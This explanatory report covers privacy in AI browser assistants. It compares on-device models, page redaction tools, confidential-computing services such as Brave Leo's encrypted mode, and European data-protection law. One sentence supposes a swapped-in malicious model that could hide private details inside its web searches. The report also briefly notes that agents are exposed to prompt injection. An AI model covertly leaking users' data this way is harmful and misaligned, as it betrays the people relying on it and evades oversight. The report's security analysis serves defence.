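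| Test | Small model | Cloud model | Small model's score as a share of the cloud model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web: 300 tasks on popular sites | Fara1.5-9B: 63% | GPT-5.4: 83% | 76% |
| WebTailBench: less common kinds of task | Fara1.5-9B: 32% | GPT-5.4: 57% | 56% |
| Odysseys: long tasks across several sites | Qwen-3.5-9B: 13.5% | Claude Opus 4.6: 44.5% | 30% |

The Odysseys figures come from *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026). Many of its 200 tasks are based on people's real browsing histories. In one task, the agent must plan a trip to all 30 major-league baseball stadiums. Part of the gap in the Odysseys row is due to training, because Qwen-3.5-9B is a general model and Fara1.5-9B is a version of it that Microsoft trained further for browsing.

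Small differences in reliability also add up over a long task. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 97%, and neither can recover from a mistake, the first finishes a 10-step task 90% of the time and the second 74%. Over 80 steps, about the average for Opus 4.6 in Odysseys, the figures are 45% and 9%.

Local models are improving quickly. *RMSWeb* (August 2026) reports 66% on Online-Mind2Web for a model with 8 billion parameters, compared with 34% for Microsoft's previous 7-billion-parameter model. Cloud models have improved too, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both replaced the ones in the table. A local model can also be strong in one area and weak in another. In *OpenJarvis* (2026), a Gemma 4 model small enough for a well-equipped laptop had the highest score of any model, including the cloud models, on a programming test but did poorly as an agent.

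### What shipped products do locally

Chrome can download a small model called Gemini Nano to computers that are powerful enough. Websites can use it to summarise text, but they receive the summary and can send it to their own servers. Since May 2025, Chrome has also used Gemini Nano to look for signs of a scam on suspicious pages, for users who have turned on Enhanced Protection. Chrome sends the model's findings to Google, which makes the final decision. The Gemini in Chrome side panel has a similar name but uses Google's servers, so a user who knows that Chrome has a local model could easily assume that it answers questions in the side panel.

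Apple has two on-device language models. The larger one has 20 billion parameters, too many for a phone's working memory, so the device keeps them in flash storage and loads the 1 to 4 billion that suit the request. Harder requests go to larger models on servers with protected hardware. According to Apple, the most capable of these models handles "agentic tool use" and runs in Google's cloud, so the tasks that read the most pages are also the most likely to leave the device.

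Firefox translates pages and suggests descriptions for images in PDFs with small local models. According to Mozilla's *Firefox Privacy Notice*, the page content and tab addresses stay on the device. Firefox's Shake to Summarize feature runs locally on phones that support it. On other phones, Firefox sends the page to a Mozilla server, which returns a summary and keeps neither the page nor the summary.

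In Mozilla's Smart Window, the local model only sorts requests into chats and searches, and the chats still go to servers. Mozilla says the assistant may use memories, browsing context or earlier chats to tailor a search, so the search company can also receive details the user never typed.

Before Atlas closed, users on macOS 26 could have their own computer summarise the pages they visited for browser memories, so OpenAI didn't receive the pages for that purpose. Apple (2025) had recently given app developers access to its on-device model, which may explain why the option required the new system, though OpenAI didn't name the model. The option didn't cover the sidebar, so if a patient asked the sidebar about a hospital letter, the letter still went to OpenAI's servers.

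Disconnecting from the internet is a simple way to check whether a feature needs a server. If the assistant can still summarise an open page, the model is on the device. The test doesn't rule out the browser sending data once the connection returns.

### Sending fewer pages, or less of each page

The simplest way to send less is to leave out whole pages. Atlas let users hide a page from ChatGPT, which kept it out of both answers and browser memories, but users had to remember to do this before they opened the page. A browser can instead withhold pages by default and ask for permission on each new website, which protects people only if they read the question.

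A signed-out mode limits which accounts an agent can reach, but it may not stop the vendor from keeping the conversation. In an Atlas incognito window, the user was signed out of ChatGPT and the chat didn't enter their history, but OpenAI kept it for 30 days, separate from the account, to detect abuse. If the chat included a letter naming a patient, keeping it separate from the account would have done very little to protect that patient.

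The browser can also search the page locally and send only the relevant passages. Sending five 200-token passages from a 10,000-token page gives the vendor a tenth of the page. *CORE* (2025) applies a similar idea to phone agents. A local model chooses which blocks of the screen the cloud model needs, and adds more if the cloud model can't determine the next step. Local selection works well for keeping a neighbouring email out of a request, but it protects the hospital letter less because the passage that answers the question is probably the one with the diagnosis.

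Some tasks depend on a private value but can be done without sending it to the cloud model. *PAAC* (2026) gives the example of someone who wants to know what will be left in their account after rent. The device replaces the two amounts with the labels BALANCE and RENT, the cloud model returns an instruction to subtract RENT from BALANCE, and the device does the calculation with the real amounts. This wouldn't work if the user asked whether they could afford the rent in the long run, because the model would need at least approximate amounts.

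### PrivWeb

*PrivWeb* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that removes private information from a page before a web agent receives it. The tool extracts the text from the page's DOM and gives each piece an identifier. A local model, Qwen3-8B, marks the pieces that contain private information. The tool then either deletes them from the agent's copy or redraws the page without them and takes a screenshot.

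It blocks everything it detects unless the user allows it. For financial details, identity numbers, online identities and email addresses, it pauses the agent and asks the user. For names, addresses, health information and other categories, it shows a notice in a side panel and lets the agent continue without that information.

To test the detector, the researchers recorded 107 browsing sessions and marked 2,189 private items by hand. Qwen3-8B averaged 75.4% accuracy across 13 categories of private information, compared with 82.1% for GPT-4o, a cloud model, and 58.9% for the smaller Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-8B scored 100% on health and financial information but 75% on names and 72.5% on identity numbers. The perfect scores may rest on few examples, since the researchers say only that each category had at least ten.

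The detector took 6.4 seconds per page. The recorded tasks averaged 19 steps, so checking the page at every step would add about two minutes to a task.

In the user study, 14 people with an average age of 23 tried PrivWeb and two reduced versions of it. One showed what the agent was reading but gave no way to stop it, and the other showed nothing. Thirteen of the 14 preferred the full version. Participants rated it better at protecting personal information than either alternative, and it didn't significantly increase their mental effort. They found the version with notices but no control more frustrating, and one participant thought it would almost be better not to be told at all.

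These results are about how protected people felt. Participants' ratings of control and willingness to use the tool didn't differ significantly between versions. They also seldom corrected the detector's mistakes, which suggests most users wouldn't catch what it missed. PrivWeb also can't read text in images or embedded PDFs, a common format for hospital letters.

### What redaction costs

A redaction tool protects only what it detects. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) makes the point with email addresses: if the detector finds 95% of them, 5% leak. On a page with 20 addresses, the chance of catching them all would be

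0.95^20 ≈ 36%,

assuming that the misses are independent.

Private information is harder to find in screenshots than in text. *GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on finding private items in 4,080 screenshots from agents at work. The models found 52.9% of the items on Android but only 13.5% on PCs, where screens hold more text. The test was strict, since a model had to give both the right text and nearly the right position, but position matters because a tool that covers the wrong part of a screenshot leaves the private item visible.

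Hiding more also makes the agent more likely to fail. *CAPED* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for phone agents that chooses what to hide based on the task. If a user wants to send a beach photo to Bob, the filter tries to show the agent that photo and Bob's name while covering other photos and contacts. In 28 tasks with planted private details, the filter reduced the leakage score from 0.766 to 0.268. In a separate set of 116 ordinary tasks, the agent completed 64 with the filter and 77 without it.

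*PrivacyGuard* (Yuan and Li, 2026) replaces private values with labels, which reduced task completion much less than covering them did. The device records that "5th Ave." on one screen and "Apt. 24B" on another belong to the same address, and gives both the same label. If the cloud model needs the city, it requests the city part of that label, and the device fills it in. Across four cloud models and 138 phone tasks, the agents completed between five fewer and three more tasks than without protection. On the test phone, reading each screen's text took 1.1 seconds, and the tool used about 1 GB of memory.

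PrivacyGuard still exposed 21% to 22% of private values in English sessions and 12% to 14% in Chinese ones. The closest earlier system exposed about a third in English and 70% in Chinese. PrivacyGuard mainly protects names, contact details, addresses and numbers, a narrower range than the filter by Shen and colleagues covers, which probably explains part of the difference in cost.

Even when a label replaces a name, an agent can still disclose what that person did, as *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) points out. A local model can instead rewrite the text with invented but plausible details. *Anonymous-by-Construction* (2026) reports that this caught 99% of the sensitive items while keeping up to 96% accuracy on questions about the text. But this method takes far more computing than simple rules, and it would be risky for an agent that has to type the real details into a form.

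### Does local mean private?

Processing a page on the device keeps it from the vendor but may still leave a record that other people or programs can read. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), which argues for small local models, notes that logs, disk security and usage statistics still matter for privacy.

Malware is the most serious threat. Any program running under the user's account can easily read the summaries that OpenAI's Computer History saves as plain text after processing on its servers. Disk encryption protects a laptop stolen while switched off, but it doesn't stop malware while the user is signed in, because the disk is already unlocked. Zhang and colleagues, Yuan and Li, and Shen and colleagues all assume that nobody has broken into the device, so their tools don't address this problem.

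Other people may also use the computer. OpenAI warned Atlas users that anyone who shared their account or device could see their browser memories. For someone secretly planning a divorce, a spouse who knows the laptop's password may be a greater danger than a company's staff. Backup and synchronisation can also copy a local file to a server, which the user may not think of as an upload.

Some people therefore argue that a well-run cloud is safer than a neglected laptop. A large vendor has security staff, installs updates quickly and watches for intruders, while many people put off updates for months and install extensions they know nothing about. This is a good reason not to keep a detailed, unencrypted browsing record on a laptop, but a weaker reason to send pages to a vendor, because people use cloud assistants from the same neglected laptops. Malware can read a page when the browser displays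 it, and may be able to open the user's chat history with a stolen session cookie.

Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that malware gets into the laptop and a 1% chance that thieves break into the vendor, and that either would expose the same records. If the records are only on the laptop, the risk is 5%. If they are on the vendor's servers and the laptop can open them, it is

1 − 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 6%.

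The cloud is safer only if someone with the laptop can't open the records, for example because the service asks for a separate password each time. That could help the person planning a divorce. But a local assistant that keeps no history would protect them from both their spouse and the vendor, as long as they didn't need to return to the conversation.

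## Can confidential computing keep the vendor from reading the data, and how do the options compare?

Confidential computing lets a large model in a data centre process a page without exposing it to the people who run the data centre. Ordinary encryption protects the page in transit and on the server's disks, but the server has to decrypt the page before the model can process it. An administrator or intruder who controls the server can then read it. With confidential computing, the server decrypts the page and runs the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read.

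Confidential computing could give people much of the privacy of a local model without its weaker performance. Apple, Google, Meta and Brave all use it for some products, but few AI browsers offer it. Its protection depends on the software inside the trusted execution environment (TEE), and in November 2026 an intruder exploited a flaw in that software at the company that runs Brave's protected model.

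### One request, step by step

A patient might ask Leo, the assistant in the Brave browser, to explain a letter from a hospital. In October 2026 Brave introduced an encrypted mode for Leo. The mode is still in beta and works with one model, GLM 5.3 Flash from the Chinese company Z.ai. The company NEAR AI runs the model. In *Никакой магии, чистый хардварный параноический кайф*, a Russian security-news article, Antipov (2026) describes how the system handles a request.

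The protection starts with two chips. An Intel processor isolates a virtual machine's memory from the server's administrator, and an Nvidia graphics processor runs the model's calculations in a similar protected mode. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, explains why both need protection. The graphics processor does most of the computation, but the program that directs it runs on the main processor and handles the readable text. Users have to trust that Intel and Nvidia built these protections properly.

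The server then has to show what software it is running, through a process called remote attestation. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single line, and signs it with a key built into the chip. A verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the published code. Ideally the patient's browser would do this, but for now Brave's servers do it and the browser relies on the result.

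Next, the browser gets a public key that belongs to the TEE. The TEE holds a secret number *s* and publishes S = *s*G, where G is a fixed point on a mathematical curve. For each request, the browser picks a new secret number *e* and sends E = *e*G with the message. Both sides can then calculate the same value:

*e*S = *es*G = *s*E.

Someone who sees only S and E can't feasibly work out the value. The browser turns it into a key that encrypts the question, the letter and the earlier conversation.

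This protection fails if the browser gets the wrong public key. An intruder who took over Brave's servers could supply their own key and read the data the browser encrypts with it. Brave plans to move the attestation check into the browser and publish a log of keys so outsiders can confirm that everyone receives the same ones.

The browser uses a protocol called Oblivious HTTP to send the encrypted request through Brave's relay. The relay receives the patient's network address but can't decrypt the letter. It removes the address before passing the request to NEAR AI, where the TEE decrypts the letter. Mozilla's server also hides a Smart Window user's address from the company that runs the model, but it handles the prompt in readable form.

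The patient has to trust the two companies not to combine what they know. The letter may also name the patient, so privacy depends mainly on the encryption and the TEE.

Inside the TEE, the software decrypts the request, the model writes an answer, and the software encrypts it for the browser. If the answer requires a search, the server sends a query to Brave's search engine. Brave says this doesn't reveal the conversation. The query may still name a rare disease, though the search engine doesn't see the patient's address.

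Finally, the software discards the conversation. Brave says that neither it nor NEAR AI stores chats, and that the history stays on the user's device. The browser therefore encrypts and resends the whole conversation with each follow-up question.

The patient can't see whether the server has cleared its memory. But if the published code deletes the text and the server's fingerprint matches that code, the patient has better evidence than a privacy policy. That evidence depends on the code being correct, so someone has to have read it carefully.

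Brave's attestation also doesn't yet prove which parameters the server has loaded, according to Antipov, so someone could in principle swap in a different model. A malicious model might give bad advice or hide private details in its web searches. Brave plans to add a check of the parameters later. However, *Brave Browser AI Leo Gets End-to-end Encrypted Chat*, a forum copy of Brave's announcement, states that the attestation confirms the integrity of the model as well as the code.

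### Four systems compared

| System | Protected hardware | What outsiders can check | Where the company uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple's own chips; in Google's data centres, Intel processors, Nvidia graphics processors and Google's Titan security chip | Published server software, source code for some parts, and test access to live servers | Demanding Apple Intelligence features |
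| Google's Private AI Compute | AMD processors and Google's own AI chips (TPUs) | Fingerprints of server programs, and a summary of an outside audit | Magic Cue and Recorder on Pixel phones |
| Meta's Private Processing | A TEE-based system | A technical white paper | AI features in WhatsApp |
| Brave Leo's encrypted chats | Intel processors and Nvidia graphics processors, run by NEAR AI | Published code for parts of the system | Leo chats with GLM 5.3 Flash |

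Apple gives outsiders the most to examine. It introduced Private Cloud Compute on its own chips in 2024. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the 2026 extension to Google's data centres, where Apple still controls the software and its devices trust only software it has approved. Apple promises to publish every program that runs on the servers and to let researchers test live machines. AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* reports that Apple also released source code for some components, including the one that creates and checks attestations. Apple's rewards for reporting security flaws start at $50,000.

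The accounting firm Ernst & Young has also examined part of the system. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) report covers Apple's controls over the system that sets up Private Cloud Compute. It covers the year to 30 April 2026, before Apple announced the extension to Google's data centres. Apple said the new servers would get the full set of protections gradually over the summer, so the earliest users may have had fewer of them.

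According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the company's system separates a user's identity from their request in two ways. Outside companies run relays that hide the user's network address. One server also checks the user's device and issues an anonymous token, which another server accepts without receiving the user's identity. The system discards the user's data when the session ends.

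Server verification is the weaker part of Google's design. An internal Google service compares each server with Google's own reference values and gives approved servers a secret key. The user's device confirms only that the server has the key, so the user must trust that Google approved the right software. Google also publishes fingerprints of the server programs, which let outsiders see that a program has changed but not what it does. In November 2025, Google was still planning to let experts inspect the attestation evidence.

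NCC Group (2025), a security firm, audited Google's system. Ten consultants spent a total of 100 person-days on the audit, which included a source-code review of the server that first receives requests. The audit covered Google's AI chips but excluded the phone apps and the AMD-based confidential computing platform, so it assumed that AMD's protection works.

Meta, which built its system for WhatsApp, commits in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) to keeping the AI features optional and letting people stop others from using them on messages in their most sensitive chats. This gives some control to bystanders, who usually have none when a friend opens an email from them with a browser assistant running.

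On 13 May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, which uses the same system for private conversations with its assistant. Cross-Border Data Forum's *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* describes this as the biggest structural change in consumer chatbot privacy in two years. Meta doesn't save the conversations on its servers, so users can't return to them, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp*. The company also plans an assistant that can read an existing WhatsApp conversation and reply privately to one participant.

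That kind of feature worries some privacy advocates. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), who write for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, question whether protected servers solve the problem. With end-to-end encryption, mathematics guarantees that only the people in a conversation can read it. A TEE also requires trust in chips and software.

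This concern is stronger for messaging than for browsing. Sending an encrypted message to a TEE adds a place where someone might read it. But a person who would otherwise send a bank page to an ordinary cloud model gains protection by using a TEE.

### Do AI browsers use it?

Of the four systems, only Brave's clearly serves a browser assistant, Leo. Brave's announcement gives the example of someone asking about lab results that are open beside the assistant. But Leo's encrypted mode doesn't yet support every function, and it doesn't cover other models. Brave is also testing an agent, called AI browsing, and mentions using models such as Claude Sonnet for it. The agent, which is likely to read more pages than any other part of the product, can therefore run outside the encrypted mode.

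Apple uses its servers in Google's data centres for agents that operate other software, but it doesn't name a Safari feature in its announcement.

Google doesn't appear to use Private AI Compute, its private cloud, for Gemini in Chrome. Google's *Private AI Compute* names two features that use it, Magic Cue, which offers suggestions on Pixel phones, and summaries in the Recorder app. The terms for Gemini in Chrome also suggest that it runs elsewhere, since Google logs page content to the user's account and lets reviewers read some chats, whereas it says that only the user can access data in Private AI Compute.

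OpenAI has only started testing confidential computing. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company announced a trial with a small group of business customers on 25 November 2026. OpenAI hadn't set a price, according to *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The same article says Anthropic announced a different approach in September, in which business customers keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. This gives customers control of the stored copy, whereas OpenAI's system is meant to protect the data while the model is processing it.

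### Detecting abuse without reading the chats

A vendor that can't read conversations may miss criminals who use its model. This is the best argument against making the protection universal, and it is Anthropic's reason for keeping data from its Mythos-class models for 30 days.

OpenAI is trying to detect abuse without keeping the data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that its older safety checks for zero-data-retention customers examine one exchange at a time, while its new system, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across related exchanges. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system would send OpenAI a narrowly defined warning instead of the conversation.

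Checks can also run inside a protected system. Google's has safety modules, which NCC Group included in its audit. But if a check wrongly flags a nurse's question about a lethal dose and nobody can read the question, the vendor has to decide whether to block the nurse without knowing the context. Letting users appeal by choosing to reveal the conversation would help, but it would also pressure innocent people to give up their privacy.

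### Flaws in the protected software

On 9 November 2026, NEAR AI (2026) reported that an intruder had exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program it uses to run models, and gained control of software on one server. On 8 November, the intruder could have read requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. NEAR AI acknowledges that confidential computing protects data from the server's operator but not from a flaw in the software inside the TEE.

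It doesn't say whether any of those requests came from Brave users, who have reason to ask because one of the vulnerable configurations was for GLM 5.3 Flash, the model Brave uses. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) links to the configuration and explains the attack. SGLang's function for updating a model can turn incoming data into running code. An administrator is meant to protect the function with a password, but NEAR AI never set one. A second flaw, in NEAR AI's own software, let a request from outside reach the function.

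Attestation correctly identified the software on the server, but that software was vulnerable. Anyone who read the public configuration could also see that the password was missing. Volunteer reviewers from teemoon, a company that makes an app for NEAR AI, had pointed this out in August, but they missed the flaw that let outsiders in and the function that could run code.

The incident is still less serious than a similar break-in at a vendor that keeps chats. Take the earlier example of someone who has four conversations a day, and suppose an intruder watches the server for three days. If the server stores nothing, the intruder can see

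4 × 3 = 12 conversations.

If the vendor also has 18 months of stored chats, the figure is

4 × (548 + 3) = 2,204 conversations.

The intruder took chat histories from 18 agents on NEAR AI's older systems that were still running outside the TEE. But NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had opened stored conversations from its discontinued chat product.

In another case, a company advertised a TEE but didn't use it properly. The security researcher HD Moore put fake secrets into prompts, sent them to many AI hosting companies and watched for attempts to use the secrets. OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to such companies, then dropped three of them. It also removed 125 of their services from its zero-data-retention list, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026).

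Miller reports that one of the three was apparently Phala, which offers only models that run in TEEs. The breached server was in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE's protection, and the intruder also got into a monitoring system outside the TEE. A client that required valid attestation of the protected mode should have refused to send data to that server.

A sample of three companies is too small to show that TEE companies are less secure than others, although one in three looks high given that TEE companies handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic.

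Miller also describes a flaw in the encryption offered by Venice, which resells access to models run by NEAR AI and Phala. The user's software encrypts the question, but the key for encrypting the answer is sent outside the encrypted part, in a section of the request that Venice's server rewrites every time. An employee or an intruder could replace the key with their own and read the answer, which might repeat most of a hospital letter. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, had missed the flaw.

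Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these smaller companies' systems, a 2025 review of a component called dstack. Apple and Google can pay for far more scrutiny. Publishing code makes an audit possible, but the NEAR AI and Venice cases suggest that a handful of volunteers isn't enough.

### Physical access to the server

A TEE mainly protects data from other software on the machine, so someone who can open the server has other ways to attack it. A technician could attach a probe between the processor and its memory. The probe would capture encrypted data, but some hardware always encrypts the same value at the same memory location in the same way, so an attacker may be able to work out secrets by watching for repetitions.

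The key that signs attestations would be the most valuable one to steal. A thief who had it could make an ordinary server look like a protected one and read whatever people sent to it. The thief might not need to enter a data centre, because they could buy a machine of the same type and extract its key. They would still have to redirect users' requests to the fake server.

Apple's design addresses both problems. It keeps a permanent record of all the Google hardware in the system, so a machine bought elsewhere should fail the check even with a genuine signature. For the parts that could leak user data, Apple also requires attestation based on chips from at least two independent makers, so a thief would have to steal keys from each.

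Google relies partly on guarding its data centres. Its relays also make it harder to pick out a particular person's request. The relays would help protect a targeted politician, but they wouldn't stop an attacker willing to read anyone's messages.

Physical attacks take skill and preparation, so flaws like the one at NEAR AI are a bigger threat to most people. Physical attacks are more of a concern when a small company rents space in someone else's data centre, because the company may not know who can reach its machines.

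### What encrypted traffic reveals

Encryption hides the words of an answer but not necessarily their length. Assistants usually send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it. Brave encrypts these pieces with AES-128-GCM, which keeps each piece the same length and adds a 16-byte tag. If a service sent each word separately without padding, "flu" would take 19 bytes and "hypertension" 28.

Anyone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider or employer, could record these lengths and the pauses between them. They could then train a program on answers about known topics and use it to guess the topic of a new one. A TEE doesn't prevent this, because the lengths and pauses are visible in the traffic outside it.

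How useful the guesses are depends on how common the topic is. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations is about abortion, and a program detects 90% of them but also flags 1% of all other conversations. These figures are invented. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 999, so the share of flagged conversations that are about abortion would be

90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8%.

That makes the method poor at searching a whole population. It is more dangerous for someone already under suspicion, such as a patient in a place where abortion is illegal, because several flagged conversations in one week would be stronger evidence than one.

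A service can make the method less accurate by padding each piece to a standard length, adding random filler or sending several words at a time. Padding uses more data, and sending several words at a time makes the answer appear less smoothly. Sending the whole answer at once hides more, but the user has to wait for it. If the model runs on the device, the answer doesn't cross the network.

### Calculating on encrypted data

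Fully homomorphic encryption would remove the need for a TEE. The server would compute on encrypted text and return an encrypted answer without ever having the key, so even an intruder who controlled the whole machine could not read the data.

It is still far too slow for large models. Encrypted numbers are much bigger than ordinary ones, and each calculation adds a little random noise. If the noise grows too large, the user can't decrypt the result, so the server has to keep running an expensive procedure to reduce it. Some of a language model's operations are also hard to express in the additions and multiplications that the method handles best. Even if it slowed a model down by a factor of only 1,000, an answer that now takes 10 seconds would take

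10 × 1,000 = 10,000 seconds,

or nearly three hours. TEEs add much less delay. Brave's *Verifiable Privacy and Transparency* cites a benchmark in which the extra computing on Nvidia's chips was close to zero in some cases.

### Ordinary cloud, confidential cloud or the device

The table compares the three approaches when they work as intended. "Confidential cloud" means a system like Brave's or Google's that stores no conversations on the server. A vendor could also use a TEE and save an encrypted history, but whether the vendor could read that history would depend largely on who held the key.

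| | Ordinary cloud | Confidential cloud | On the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | High risk by default: many vendors keep chats for months or until the user deletes them. | Low: the server discards the conversation, though the device may keep a copy. | None at the vendor, but the browser may save a history on the device. |
| Training | Depends on the settings: several vendors train on consumer chats unless the user opts out. | Low: the vendor has no readable conversation to train on unless the user sends it as feedback. | Low: the vendor receives nothing unless the user chooses to share it. |
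| Legal demand | High: a court can order the vendor to produce what it has stored. | Lower: the vendor has no saved chat to produce, but a court can still seek the copy on the device. | Lower: the vendor has nothing, so the demand has to go to the user. |
| Breach | High: a thief may get months of conversations from many people. | Medium: an intruder may read live requests but finds no archive. | Medium: malware can read whatever is saved, but only for the people who use that device. |
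| Profiling | High: the vendor can combine pages, chats and account details. | Low for content, though the relay's operator may see when and how often someone asks. | Low: the vendor sees no pages, but a local profile may be open to others who use the device. |
| Leakage by the agent | High: websites see what the agent types and clicks. | High: the TEE doesn't change what the agent does on a website. | High: websites see the same actions, and a small model may be easier to trick. |
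| Capability | Highest: vendors offer their newest models this way. | High, but with less choice: Brave's encrypted mode supports one model. | Enough for many questions about a page, but much weaker on long tasks. |
| Cost | Low for the user: vendors share expensive servers among many people. | Slightly higher for the vendor, which has to pay for secure hardware, checks and audits. | No charge per question, but the user needs a fairly powerful computer. |

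A zero-data-retention contract puts an ordinary cloud service between the first two columns. A thief or a court can obtain much less, but the vendor's servers still handle readable text, and the customer has to trust the vendor to keep its promise. That trust matters because the prompts stolen in HD Moore's test involved companies whose services OpenRouter had listed as eligible for zero retention.

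The row on agents barely changes because it concerns websites rather than the vendor. Brave (2026) makes the same point about prompt injection, which affects both on-device and cloud models.

For a question about one sensitive page, a local model is the safest choice if its answer is good enough and nobody else can get into the device. A confidential cloud is more useful for harder questions. LibertAI's *GLM-5.3-Flash NVFP4 (weight-only)* lists Nvidia's H100 and B200, which are built for data centres, not laptops, among the hardware verified for running Brave's model.

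## What do European data protection rules require?

European law lets an AI browser's vendor read an inbox to summarise it, but gives the vendor much less freedom to reuse the emails. The main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018. The UK kept a very similar version after leaving the EU. As of early December 2026, no European or UK regulator appears to have ruled on an AI browser, so lawyers have to rely on general rules and cases about other products.

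Suppose a user in Germany opens a personal inbox and asks the assistant to summarise it. The page shows 40 emails from 25 people, including a colleague who says they are off work with depression.

### Who is responsible

Most GDPR duties fall on the controller, the party that decides why and how personal data is used. A processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. OpenAI names its Irish company as the controller for users in the European Economic Area (EEA) and Switzerland. A vendor that trains on chats is pursuing its own purpose, which weakens any argument that it is only a processor acting on the user's instructions. That argument might work for a vendor that used the data only to answer the user and then deleted it.

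The user has no GDPR duties here, because the law exempts people who handle data for purely personal or household activities. The exemption doesn't extend to the company that provides the software. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Lindqvist* (2003) that the exemption also doesn't cover publishing other people's details on an open website, so a user who posted the summary on a public forum could become a controller.

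With a work inbox, the employer is normally the controller and the AI vendor is its processor under a contract. If an employee opens the same inbox while using a consumer AI account, the vendor is a controller, and the employer's customers' emails may end up in a system the employer never approved.

### The legal basis

A controller needs one of six legal bases for each use of personal data. The table compares the bases in Google's notice of June and August 2026 with those in OpenAI's Europe policy of 4 June.

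| Use | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Answering the user | Contract | Contract |
| Handling other people's data in an email | Legitimate interests | No separate entry |
| Improving and training models | Legitimate interests | Legitimate interests |
| Remembering details between chats | Consent for the Memory feature | Contract or legitimate interests |

Contractual necessity is a suitable legal basis for processing the user's own data, because the assistant can't summarise an inbox without reading it. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that the processing must be objectively indispensable to the contract's main purpose. Reading the inbox should pass that test, but reading a bank page in the next tab probably wouldn't.

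The 25 senders have no contract with the vendor for this request, so Google relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis for processing their data. It gives the example of a user who asks Gemini to "summarize an email from a named contact". This basis requires that the company or someone else has a lawful interest, that the processing is necessary for it, and that the rights of the people affected do not outweigh it. A summary probably meets all three conditions if the vendor soon deletes the emails, since senders expect the recipient to read them and software such as spam filters to process them.

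Training is harder to justify. Vendors can point out that real conversations help them correct mistakes, that users can turn training off, and that the Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that a commercial interest can be legitimate. In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne also accepted legitimate interests as a basis for training when it refused, in an urgent case, to stop Meta from training on its users' public posts.

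Emails in a private inbox aren't public, and their senders can't opt out. The vendors also have business products that don't train on customers' data by default, which makes it harder for them to show that training on a private inbox is necessary. They have a reasonable case for training on the user's own questions but a weak one for training on other people's emails.

Google tells users to upload only content they have "rights and permissions to". Hardly anyone would ask 25 people for permission before requesting a summary. A controller also can't pass its own duties on to a user who is exempt from them.

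### Health details in someone else's email

The GDPR bans the use of data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other subjects unless a specific exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, but the user can't give it for other people whose data appears in the browsing context, such as a colleague with depression. Performing a contract or pursuing a legitimate interest does not qualify as an exception.

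The Court of Justice has interpreted these categories broadly. In 2022 it ruled that they include information that reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly, and in 2024 it treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data even when no prescription was needed. In *Meta Platforms* it held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban can cover the whole set. On a literal reading, almost any inbox summary would break the law, and ordinary webmail might too.

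AI vendors' best reply to the ban on processing sensitive data comes from *GC and Others v CNIL*, a 2019 case about search engines. The EU Court of Justice held that the ban applies to a search engine only within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities, which in practice means when someone asks it to remove a result. A Cologne court used similar reasoning for Meta's training data. The comparison with search engines works fairly well for summarizing an email, because the vendor can't know what the email contains before its software reads it. It works badly for training on the email afterwards, because a search engine links to pages that someone else has already published, whereas the vendor would be choosing to reuse a private message.

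### Limits on collecting and reusing pages

Under the principle of purpose limitation, a vendor that receives an email in order to summarise it can't use it for an incompatible purpose. Vendors try to satisfy this rule by listing model training in their privacy notices from the start. This is fairer to the user than to a colleague whose data is in the email, because the colleague has no reason to look for the notice.

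The GDPR also requires a controller to tell people when it obtains their data from someone else, unless this would take disproportionate effort. A vendor could reasonably claim this exception for the 25 senders, because it would have to extract their addresses and write to each one about a message they sent to someone else. It would still have to protect the senders' interests in other ways, such as deleting the emails quickly.

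Data minimisation means collecting only what the purpose requires, so a browser that sends the whole inbox page when the user asks about one email needs a good reason. A browser can select relevant passages on the device. If the vendor argues that the model needs the other emails to understand the thread, it would have to explain why on-device selection isn't good enough. Google warns that some of the page content Gemini uses "might not be visible to you".

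A controller must write a data protection impact assessment before starting processing that is likely to be high-risk, describing the risks and how it will reduce them. European regulators have published nine warning signs, and two are usually enough to require an assessment. An AI browser can easily have three: sensitive data, large scale and new technology. Vendors don't have to publish these assessments, so outsiders usually can't tell how thorough they are. But regulators do check, and in July 2026 the Italian authority fined the company behind Character.AI €158,000, partly because it had completed its assessment late, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*.

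### Access, erasure and transfers

The user can ask the vendor for a copy of their personal data, and the vendor normally has a month to reply. The request should cover stored page content and memories as well as chats. The user can also ask for deletion, or object to any use based on legitimate interests. After an objection, the vendor must stop that use unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

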